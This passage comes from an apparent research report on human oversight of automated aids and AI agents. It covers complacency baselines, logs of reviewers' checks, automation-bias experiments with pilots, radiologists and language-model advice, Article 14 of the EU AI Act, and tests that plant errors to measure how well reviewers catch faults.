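The rule's weakness is that it needs numbers few teams have, starting with the error rate. Suppose a team spends 25 hours checking 100 changes and finds no faults. If 2% of changes are faulty and a check catches 80% of faults, the chance of finding none is 20%. If 0.5% are faulty, the chance is 67%. The result favours the lower rate but doesn't settle the question, and the right policy at one rate is the opposite of the right policy at the other. Some checks are therefore worth making for the information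 alone, even when the faults they catch don't justify the time. Without any checks, the team would also have stopped learning whether the agent has got worse.

If a reviewer's skills decline until a 15-minute reading catches only 25% of faults, a check at the 2% error rate saves 12 minutes, less than the reading takes. By the formula, this reviewer should stop checking and so isn't complacent. Their reading has become a poor use of time, but the changes still need review, so the team should retrain this reviewer or find a better one.

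The baseline also depends on whose estimate of the error rate goes into the formula. A reviewer with miscalibrated trust, who believes the rate is 0.5% when it is really 2%, checks as much as their own estimate calls for but too little for the true rate. A better estimate would fix that, but it wouldn't fix the under-checking of someone who checks less than their own estimate calls for. An evaluator can distinguish the two by asking reviewers for their estimates and calculating a baseline from each rate.

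The loss raises a similar difficulty, since the 40 hours fall on the team. If the reviewer personally loses only an hour when a fault gets through, even a 2% error rate doesn't justify 15 minutes of reading from the reviewer's point of view. A baseline for complacency has to use the loss to whoever relies on the review, though the time the reviewer stands to lose may well explain what the reviewer does.

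### Clicks, minutes, tests and glances

An evaluator who has a baseline also needs to observe how much people check. This is unusually easy in AutoCAMS, because people have to click on a reading to see it and can't rely on an old reading for long. Most real work leaves a less complete record of checking.

The time people take to decide is the easiest measure to record but the hardest to interpret. Reichenbach and colleagues measured the time from the alarm until participants accepted or rejected the diagnosis, as well as the share of readings they opened. The early failure raised the share opened but had no significant effect on the time, so an evaluator who recorded only time would have missed the change. Long times are also ambiguous. The programmers in section 1 looked longer at code with an AI label but showed no sign of reading it more closely. Very short times are more informative,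 because a reviewer who approves 400 changed lines in eight seconds can't have read them properly.

In software, a log can also record the tests a reviewer runs. The number of tests matters less than whether any of them could have detected the fault. Rerunning the agent's own tests after they have passed provides almost no new information. A single new test that withdraws an employee's access and then tries to open a file would have exposed the permissions fault.

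Eye movements are a closer measure of attention, and they help show whether people who miss more are also looking less, which the experiments of the 1990s left open. For *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman recorded where air traffic controllers looked. Those who missed the conflict that the aid had failed to flag had looked less at the radar display, where they could have seen it. This is good evidence that under-checking contributed to the misses. But under-checking doesn't explain every miss, because in a 1997 experiment by Duley and colleagues, people looked at the failing display and still missed the failure.

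In the AutoCAMS logs, checking did not decline significantly as good experience with the aid built up, contrary to the usual account of how complacency develops. In the 2010 study, participants without an early failure trusted the aid more over the first three half-hour blocks, as it got one diagnosis after another right, but the share of readings they opened did not change significantly over four blocks and 20 faults. Checking did not decline significantly over nine faults in the 2008 companion study either. People differed in how much they checked, and they seem to have differed from the start. A slower decline remains possible, because an afternoon in a laboratory is short compared with months of working with the same coding agent. Complacency also does not seem limited to one design of aid. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012)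 compared aids that took over more or less of the work and found signs of complacency regardless.

### Traces of people working with language models

Researchers have begun to collect similar records from people who use chatbots. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants a quiz, an article to summarise and a trip to plan, with help from a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses, copying, pasting, pauses of three seconds or more, and switches to other windows. The researchers grouped similar sequences of actions and compared them with how much misinformation ended up in each person's final answers.

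Participants who passed on little misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start, move around the page in small steps, and edit what they pasted. Those who passed on a lot often skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept returning to the model's answers. Some of them hesitated and asked the model follow-up questions, then accepted the misinformation anyway. The answers to those questions came from the same source as the error, as with the hourly positions on the Royal Majesty, even though the questions look like checks in a log.

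These patterns correlate with overreliance, but they don't measure complacency, because Liu and colleagues set no baseline for how much checking each task deserved. They also chose time limits tight enough that participants would need the model's help to finish, so someone who copied a whole section may have been careless or may have had no other way to meet the deadline. The patterns might still be useful as a warning sign when reviewing someone's work.

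*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a closer measure of verification. Its 199 participants answered six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and saw a chatbot's answer to each. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants could consult other sources, and a browser extension logged the addresses of the pages they visited. Earlier work had mostly asked people afterwards whether they had used other sources, which is a much cruder measure.

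Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. How much they checked depended more on their existing opinions of chatbots than on the particular answer. Visits to other AI systems were associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web searches were not, so the number of pages someone opened was a poor measure of how well they had checked.

Yazan and colleagues describe the constant checkers as underreliant, because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. But under the cost rule, anyone who cares about getting the answers right should check nearly all of them when half are wrong, and checking a correct answer isn't the same as rejecting it. Participants earned £0.10 for each question they answered, though, so if they cared only about that payment, a wrong answer cost them nothing and never checking was rational. They varied widely in how much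 they checked, but whether anyone checked too little depends on how much correct answers mattered.

The problem is sharper with AI agents, because many of them ask for permission before they act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It also cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A useful measure would be the number of approvals people give without any inspection. The nearest evidence in this report is Duma and colleagues' finding that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, although that figure covers projects of every kind, including some where a fault would hardly matter.

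An approval rate is a poor measure of how much a user checks. If 98% of an agent's requests are harmless, a user who examines every request and judges it correctly will approve 98% of them, only two percentage points fewer than a user who approves everything without looking. To estimate how many approvals were uninspected, an evaluator would need to know what was on the screen when the user clicked, whether the user opened the details, and whether there was time to read them.

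### What a log leaves out, and what happens once it counts

Even a detailed log covers only part of what people do. It can contain a file that stayed open for 15 minutes while the reviewer was on the phone. It will omit a conversation with the colleague who wrote the original function, and the fact that the reviewer already knows that function by heart. In the chatbot experiment, a participant who already knew the answer would have visited no pages and looked like one who didn't care. AutoCAMS avoids most of these gaps by hiding everything, but this makes checking take more effort, and people then check less. In experiments that Eisma and colleagues summarise, Fleetwood delayed each new dial that participants asked to see, which changed how long they spent looking.

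People may also behave differently because they know they are being recorded. Liu and colleagues' participants installed the recording software themselves, uploaded the files after each task, and knew they might be paid less if they didn't take the work seriously. They probably checked at least as carefully as usual, so the study may understate how casually people use chatbots.

The distortion gets worse when a manager turns the measure into a target. Opening a file takes a second, compared with 15 minutes to read it. If the team rewards reviewers for the share of files they open, the easiest response is to open them all and read as little as before. The score then rises to 100% and no longer reflects how much reviewers check.

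More precise monitoring can even reduce honest effort. *More monitoring can induce less effort* (Cowen and Glazer, 1996) showed that this may happen when pay drops sharply once observed shirking passes a threshold. Suppose a team penalises any reviewer found to have read fewer than 80% of their changes, and can tell whether a change was read or just clicked through. If a manager judges this from five changes picked at random each month, a reviewer who reads exactly 80% has about a 26% chance of a penalty. One who reads 95% has only about a 2% chance, so a cautious reviewer will read well over the minimum. If the manager instead sees a complete record, reading exactly 80% carries no risk of a penalty, so the reviewer no longer has a reason to read more. The reviewer can also choose which 20% to skip, and skipping the long, difficult changes saves the most time.

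A log of reviewers' checks is most trustworthy when nobody's pay or standing depends on it. Otherwise, the team needs a score that reviewers can't raise just by clicking, such as the share of planted faults they find.

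## Automation bias: following the aid against the evidence at hand

A log of checks records what a person opened, but not what they concluded from it. In the permissions example, a reviewer who saw the fault in the code had checked enough, but approved the change anyway because they believed the agent's assurance.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied how pilots use cockpit computers, introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996. In a 1998 study of airline pilots, they and their colleagues used it for the errors people make when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to accept what the computer indicates.

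They divided the errors into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a security scanner fails to detect a fault and the reviewer overlooks it too. A commission error is following the aid when it is wrong, as when the agent recommends deleting a test that the program still needs and the reviewer agrees.

The phrase "seeking and processing" covers both people who never looked at the other evidence and people who looked at it and overruled it, so the definition overlaps with complacency. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and used the two terms interchangeably for simplicity, noting that researchers disagree about whether they are distinct. The experiments that established automation bias don't settle whether the two are distinct, because most recorded what people did but not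 what they looked at.

### Pilots, students and mammograms

The best-known experiments date from 1992 to 2004 and tested aids that predate current AI. In the earliest, Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani gave professional flight crews a simulated engine fire. Some crews used a paper checklist, and others used an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft and pointed them to the wrong engine. Crews with the electronic checklist discussed less information before deciding, and 75% of them shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper. Since the situation was confusing even with a paper checklist, the electronic one accounts for only about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

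In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, a warning message falsely reported an engine fire while the engine's other instruments stayed normal. Every pilot who got the warning shut down the engine. When they explained their decisions afterwards, they often remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. The shutdown itself could be defended as a precaution, since ignoring a real fire is usually much worse than flying on one engine. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors.

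The clearest numbers come from an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a landmark. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and said which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told participants that the aid was not completely reliable, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

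Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, because they did much better on the 88 events that the aid handled properly.

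These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%. They still followed its instructions against gauges that they knew to be perfect. This is difficult to explain as miscalibrated trust, although Skitka collected the estimates at the end, after the students had seen the aid fail, and they may have thought it more accurate at the start.

Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found many omission errors in breast screening with an aid that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. They chose a set of films that included many cancers the aid had failed to mark. Specialists who read the films without the aid detected 46% of these cancers, while a separate group who had the aid detected 21%.

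### Not looking, overruling, and not taking in

Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways a person can make a commission error. The person may fail to look at the evidence that contradicts the aid. They may look at it and understand it, but discount it. Or they may look at it without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues compare to "looking-but-not-seeing".

In the first experiments with AutoCAMS, the spacecraft simulation, only a minority of the participants who had checked everything followed the false diagnosis. Most of the errors therefore seemed to result from incomplete checking, and Manzey and colleagues attributed them to the same withdrawal of attention that makes people miss failures when they monitor a machine.

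Later results from the same group complicated this. About half of the participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to refute it, so a log would have shown that they checked fully. The time these participants spent on the readings suggested that many had not noticed the contradiction, rather than noticing it and deciding to believe the aid anyway. Someone who notices that a tank level contradicts the diagnosis needs time to work out why. The follow-up by Reichenbach and colleagues supported this explanation. Some participants did seem to discount the contradictory readings, but others had opened them without registering what they showed. The pilots who remembered signs of a fire that never happened may have made a similar mistake, seeing what the warning led them to expect.

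Sometimes people can check an aid without opening anything. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, in which pilots dealt with ice on either the wings or the tail. The two call for different responses, and a pilot can feel the difference in how the aircraft moves. When an aid got the location wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it despite what they could feel. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response than when it only named the problem.

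The word "bias" fits discounting best, because the person had the contrary evidence and gave it too little weight. Not looking at the evidence is better called complacency, provided that the normative baseline required checking it. Someone who doesn't look is also using the aid in place of the evidence, which is part of the usual definition of automation bias. But a team that uses the label for both can't tell from it whether the reviewer needs more time with the code or needs to take the code more seriously.

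It is harder to classify cases where people look at the evidence but don't take it in. This is a failure of attention, like complacency, but asking people to open more files won't help. Whether it is automation bias depends on how the aid affects the error. If people read a tank level correctly without a diagnosis on the screen but misread it with one, they are relying on the diagnosis instead of the evidence, and "automation bias" is a fair description. If they misread it just as often without the diagnosis, the cause is more likely to be a poor display, tiredness or lack of skill.

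By this reasoning, most omission errors are probably complacency, since the students who missed unannounced events may have stopped watching the gauges. In the abstract of *Automation*, Skitka argued that automation bias does not result from a general tendency toward complacency, because people without the aid missed far fewer of the same events. That comparison rules out general carelessness, but not complacency in the sense of checking an aid too little, because the people without the aid had no aid to check.

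A further experiment by Skitka and colleagues, published in 2000, gives some reason to keep the two kinds of error apart. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. (Working in pairs reduced neither.)

### When following the aid is the better bet

A person who follows an aid against their own evidence isn't necessarily biased, because the aid may deserve more weight. Suppose that a scan shows either a tumour or a harmless cyst, that the two are equally likely, and that the aid is right 95% of the time and the doctor 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent. They will disagree in two situations:

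- the aid is right and the doctor is wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19
- the aid is wrong and the doctor is right: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

When the doctor and the aid disagree, the aid is right in 0.19 / 0.23, or about 83%, of cases. If the two possible mistakes do equal harm, a doctor with no other information should follow the aid every time. A doctor who does this will abandon every correct diagnosis that the aid contradicts, and a test that counted only those cases would show complete automation bias.

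The mammography result is open to this objection. Suppose that an aid marks 90% of films with cancer and half of films without. A film without cancer is then five times as likely to be unmarked (50%) as a film with cancer (10%), so a reader who would otherwise put the chance of cancer at 5% should lower it to about 1% when the film is unmarked. This is sensible in ordinary screening, but if the test set includes many cancers that the aid missed, the same habit will lead readers to miss many of them too. Alberdi and colleagues showed that the aid changed what readers detected, but not that readers gave it more weight than it usually deserved.

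Skitka's experiment largely avoids the problem because the gauges were perfect and the students knew it. Whenever the aid contradicted a gauge, the aid was wrong, so its general reliability could not justify following it. Similarly, in the permissions example, the agent's description may be right 95% of the time, but the code determines what the program does, so a reviewer who has understood the code has no reason to prefer the description.

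### What a valid measure needs

The first requirement for measuring automation bias is that people also judge the same cases without the aid. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the least experienced. These gaps don't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because the correct ones may also have raised it. Ratings of the same mammograms without suggestions would separate the two effects.

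The contrary evidence must also have been available, and the person must have seen it. An evaluator can ask afterwards what a reading showed, or have people write it down before they decide. Writing it down leaves less doubt, but it also forces a check that some people would have skipped. An experiment can compare the two methods. If commission errors mostly disappear when people have to write down the reading, they weren't looking at it or weren't taking it in. If people write down the right number and still follow the aid, they are discounting the reading.

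An evaluator also needs a first judgement, recorded before the advice appears. Then it is possible to calculate how often wrong advice overturns a correct answer:

switch-to-wrong rate = correct first answers changed to the aid's wrong answer / correct first answers followed by wrong advice.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans and the aid is wrong about 20 of them. The radiologist's first answer is right for 15 of those 20, but after seeing the advice, they switch to the wrong answer on six of those 15. The switch-to-wrong rate is 6/15, or 40%. Those six switches are also 6% of all scans, but that percentage would fall if the aid became more accurate, even if the radiologist remained just as easy to mislead.

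People also change their minds without advice. If 40% of radiologists' correct answers turn wrong after they see the advice, but 10% turn wrong when they look at the same scans again without it, the advice accounts for about 30 percentage points. Code reviewers can record a verdict on the code alone before they read the agent's description of it, though they cannot give an answer before the change exists.

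People tend to stick to an answer once they have recorded it. This may make them more resistant to wrong advice than they would be at work, where the aid's answer is often on the screen from the start. Adding a separate group that sees the advice immediately would help to show how much difference recording a first answer makes.

An experimenter can test whether automation matters by attributing the same advice to either an AI system or a person. Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) did this with 265 physicians who diagnosed chest X-rays. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some of the physicians that it came from an AI system. Wrong advice made diagnoses worse whichever label it had, even though radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI. At least in that experiment, the problem seems to have been deference to advice in general.

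### Changed diagnoses and anchored estimates

For numerical judgements, researchers often measure how far a person moves toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the aid's estimate is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it completely.

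This movement can look like anchoring, in which a number pulls later estimates toward it whether or not it is informative. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people, then asked what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The number on the wheel carried no information, so any movement toward it was a mistake. Advice is usually informative, and the best policy is to move halfway toward an adviser who is equally accurate and independent.

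An experiment can separate anchoring from deference to an AI by showing different groups the same number, labelled as an AI's estimate, a colleague's estimate, or something irrelevant such as a sample's catalogue number. If people move their answers toward the catalogue number, that is anchoring. Any additional movement when the number is labelled as a colleague's estimate is ordinary advice-taking, and any movement beyond that in the AI group is due to the AI label. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) compared two of these conditions by having people guess a stranger's weight from a photograph. The average weight of advice (how far people moved from their first guess toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance) was 0.45 when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it supposedly came from other people. The algorithm label increased reliance on the advice,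 though even 0.45 isn't obviously too much.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured both changed answers and anchoring. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI system's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second limit. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test.

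With the AI's help, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of the 560 aided judgements, or about 7%, an expert followed the AI from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side. An expert followed it from the wrong side to the right one in only 29. The rate of harmful changes was 7% with or without the time limit, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it.

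The 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate must therefore be higher among correct first answers that were followed by wrong advice. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because these estimates vary a lot, and an expert who says 27% one week may say 23% a fortnight later. A second round without the AI would have shown how often experts change their answers anyway.

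Rosbach and colleagues also report an anchoring effect of about 0.5, rising from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. Their score is the size of the change in the expert's estimate, divided by that change plus the remaining distance from the AI's estimate. It ignores direction, so movement away from the AI counts as reliance on it. An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and then changes to 10% would score 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25, although the ordinary weight of advice would be −0.5. A separate statistical model that accounts for direction gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own 0.55, so the experts did move toward the AI. Whether they moved too far depends on how accurate the AI was compared with them. Much of the movement was probably justified, since the AI improved their estimates overall.

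A larger dataset suggests that clinicians often resist wrong advice. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. The clinicians answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, so each decision falls into one of eight patterns, depending on whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right or wrong. Campagner and colleagues measured automation bias with an odds ratio that compares how often clinicians gave up a correct answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it.

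The ratio was 0.19 overall, or roughly one correct answer abandoned for every five kept, and ranged from 0.02 for knee scans to 0.30 for heart traces. The corresponding ratio for keeping a wrong answer against correct advice was 2.00 overall and 6.94 for the knee scans, where the AI was about as accurate as the radiologists. Rejecting correct advice was the more common error in these studies.

Campagner and colleagues regard a ratio below or close to 1 as no significant sign of automation bias. That standard is lenient, because the ratio would still be below 1 if wrong advice overturned 45% of a hospital's correct diagnoses. Comparing how often clinicians change correct answers with and without wrong advice is more informative. All four studies also asked clinicians to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which may partly explain their reluctance to change it.

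### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give a reason for any answer, including a wrong one, and this may make its advice harder to resist. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations had no such errors. Like the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial had no unaided group, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice.

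People may also follow a model when they would otherwise have admitted that they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because a language model was likely to get these wrong, and they could always decline to answer. In one experiment the researchers prepared wrong answers in advance and let one group decide, for each question, whether to see one. People without access to this advice said "I don't know" 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those with access. In a later experiment where the advice appeared automatically, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

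In another of the experiments, access to the AI reduced "I don't know" answers from 17% to 1% and correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. So the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as admissions of ignorance. A switch-to-wrong rate would miss part of this effect because it counts only people who started with a correct answer. A test of automation bias should therefore let people decline to answer and also count changes from "I don't know" to a wrong answer.

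Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. In some conditions they gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it made sense to answer if they thought they were more than 50% likely to be right. With the AI and money at stake, their average confidence was about 74. If that reflects how likely they thought they were to be right, answering was the correct decision given what they believed. By the same standard, the people without AI answered too often, since their average confidence was 38 and they declined only 21% of the time.

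Most participants also had little evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's answer, so a mistaken belief about the AI explains much of the result better than automation bias does. It may not explain all of it, because some participants apparently knew more than they had been using. When money was at stake, participants asked for advice slightly less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4), and their correct answers rose from 10% to 17% although the advice was no better.

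### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, mentions automation bias by name. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, education and medical devices. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

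When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, most of its rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amended Act gives the date in force.

Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who think the Act does not deal adequately with automation bias. The experiments partly support this view where awareness is concerned. Skitka's students knew their aid made mistakes and still followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and the physicians in Pakistan had trained in the use of AI. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors in the 2000 experiment, so awareness may help people who would otherwise follow a wrong recommendation. But the training did not help people notice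 problems the aid failed to mention. Article 14 also sets no limit on how often overseers may accept wrong output, so a provider could warn users about automation bias without testing whether the warning changes what they do.

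## Tests with planted errors: design, scoring and limits

To find out whether a warning about automation bias changes what people accept, an evaluator has to know which of the aid's outputs were wrong. Ordinary work rarely provides enough wrong outputs. If 2% of a coding agent's changes are faulty, a reviewer has to review about 1,000 changes to encounter 20 faulty ones, and some of those faults may never be found.

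Undiscovered faults make reviewers look better at catching faults than they are. Suppose a reviewer objects to 12 of 20 faulty changes and approves the other eight. If only four of those eight cause trouble that the team traces back to them, the team knows of 16 faults and thinks the reviewer caught 75% of them, when the true figure is 60%.

Natural faults take a lot of work to collect, even where good records exist. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, wanted real bugs to test AI code reviewers on. They could not rely on human reviewers' comments alone, because reviewers miss valid problems. So they also took 195,075 pull requests that appeared to fix something and looked for the earlier changes that had introduced the bugs. After sampling and filtering, 689 cases remained. Their method traces each bug to the last change made to the faulty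 lines before the fix, but that change may only have tidied them up, so they had a language model check the results.

A planted error is a fault that an evaluator puts into the work to see whether a reviewer finds it. The evaluator knows where each fault is and decides how many there are.

### False bombs in real luggage

Software testers have planted faults for decades. In 1978 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described how to judge a program's automated tests by making many copies of the program, putting one small fault in each, and counting how many copies fail the tests. The idea of planting errors to test people is older. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

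Many airports now routinely plant threats in the X-ray images of luggage that security officers inspect, because the officers almost never see a real bomb. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, officers get one message when they find a projected threat, another when they miss one, and a third when they raise an alarm on a bag with no projected threat.

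*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport found 88% of the projected threats. Earlier studies reported about 80% and 90%. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

These scores probably overstate how well officers would detect real threats. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 officers rated 600 of the images and judged about a third of them unrealistic. Some projected objects seemed to pass through other things in the luggage, and others, such as a gun on top of a small purse, lay where no terrorist would put them. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat added to a bag. The scores are still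 useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

Planted threats are frequent enough to reveal changes in detection that real threats are too rare to show. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport screening, describes a study in which officers' hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes when their workload was high, then declined faster as the shift went on.

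### Designing a test

A team that wants to test its reviewers first has to name the kind of fault it cares about. The description should be specific enough for someone to write 20 versions of the fault, such as "changes that let people keep access after an administrator has withdrawn it" rather than "security bugs". Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend planting errors when natural ones are too rare, but point out that the results apply only to the planted classes of error.

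The team then checks the surrounding work for other faults. If a change already contains one, a reviewer who rejects it may have found that fault instead of the planted one. The sound changes need the same check, or a justified objection will count as a false alarm. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, took this precaution when they tested radiologists with 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not. The clean mammograms came only from women who had shown no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

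Planted faults should also be about as hard to find as natural ones. One way is to reintroduce bugs that the team has fixed, including some that reviewers originally missed. Evans and colleagues similarly included cancers that earlier readers had overlooked. In a test of reliance on an AI agent, the faulty work also needs the kind of description the agent usually writes. If the summary is unusually hesitant, the test no longer measures how people respond to the agent's normal assurances.

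Adjusting a test's difficulty according to how people score keeps training challenging but makes the scores harder to interpret. *Aviation Security*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may replace projected threats that nearly everyone finds and reassess those that officers often miss. If the images get harder as officers improve, the average score can stay the same for years.

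Reviewers must not be able to tell which items are planted. The TSA also tests its officers by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items, and in 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat such tests at 40 airports. Officers did worse against the contractor's testers than they had against local ones. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports had trouble finding testers whom the officers wouldn't recognise. In code review, an unfamiliar account name or a missing link to the original request could reveal that a change was planted. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms invented names and plausible histories, and no radiologist reported recognising one.

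The team has to remove every planted fault before it can do harm. Unlike a projected bomb, which is only a picture, a planted security hole is a real vulnerability if it reaches the live program. The safest arrangement is for the review tool to record the reviewer's decision and then block the merge, even if the reviewer approved the change. Evans and colleagues similarly kept their cases out of any official report.

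An objection should count as a hit only if it identifies the planted fault. A reviewer who rejects the permissions change because of a badly named variable has missed the fault. Evans and colleagues had radiologists mark where they saw a lesion, which makes it possible to check whether they had found the real one.

Tests should also score false alarms, which the published airport results usually leave out. The statistic d' measures how well a person tells faulty items from sound ones. An officer who finds 88% of projected threats and stops 5% of harmless bags has a d' of about 2.8. With the same hit rate, an officer who stops 30% of harmless bags has a d' of about 1.7.

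### How many planted errors are enough

A reviewer who catches 8 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 40%, but luck plays a large part in a test that short. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of planted errors, and k is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 caught out of 20, the interval is (0.496 ± 0.235) / 1.192, or about 22% to 61%. A colleague who catches 12 of the 20 has an interval of 39% to 78%, so the test gives little reason to prefer one reviewer to the other. For 40 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 31% and 50%.

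Uncertainty about d' depends on the clean items as well. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is approximately

√[H(1 − H) / (F × h²) + A(1 − A) / (C × a²)]

H is the hit rate, A the false-alarm rate, F the number of faulty items and C the number of clean ones. The letters h and a stand for the height of the standard bell curve at z(H) and z(A). In Gan and Gan's example, people object to 50% of faulty items and 5% of clean ones. With 100 items of each kind, the two terms are 0.016 and 0.045, which gives a standard error of about 0.25. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean items, because they produce only five false alarms. Increasing the clean items to 400 lowers the standard error to 0.16, while increasing the faulty items to 400 instead lowers it to 0.22.

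A standard error of 0.25 is large compared with many differences that matter. When the hypothetical reviewer A stopped reading a quarter of the changes, A's d' fell from 2.1 to 1.7. If the team had tested A with 100 faulty and 100 clean changes both before and after, the drop would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, and chance could easily produce it.

Larger tests take a long time if the faults must stay rare. If one in every 50 changes contains a planted fault, a reviewer who sees 20 changes a day needs about 250 working days to see 100 faults. Evans and colleagues took nine months to insert 100 cases into a real clinic's work, and each case went to only one of 14 radiologists. They treated the whole practice as a single observer, so their results describe the clinic, not individual radiologists.

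These calculations also don't account for the choice of faults. If a team plants faults that are easy to spot, adding more items won't correct the score.

### "Looks Fine to Me": programmers and an agent with hidden faults

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to study how people oversee a coding agent. Most of the 36 participants described themselves as intermediate Python programmers. Each participant completed two rounds of three short tasks, and in every task the agent wrote a function for an imaginary gym or similar business. In each round, one of the agent's solutions was correct. Another had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the automated checks. The third failed the checks visibly, with a comment that pointed to the problem.

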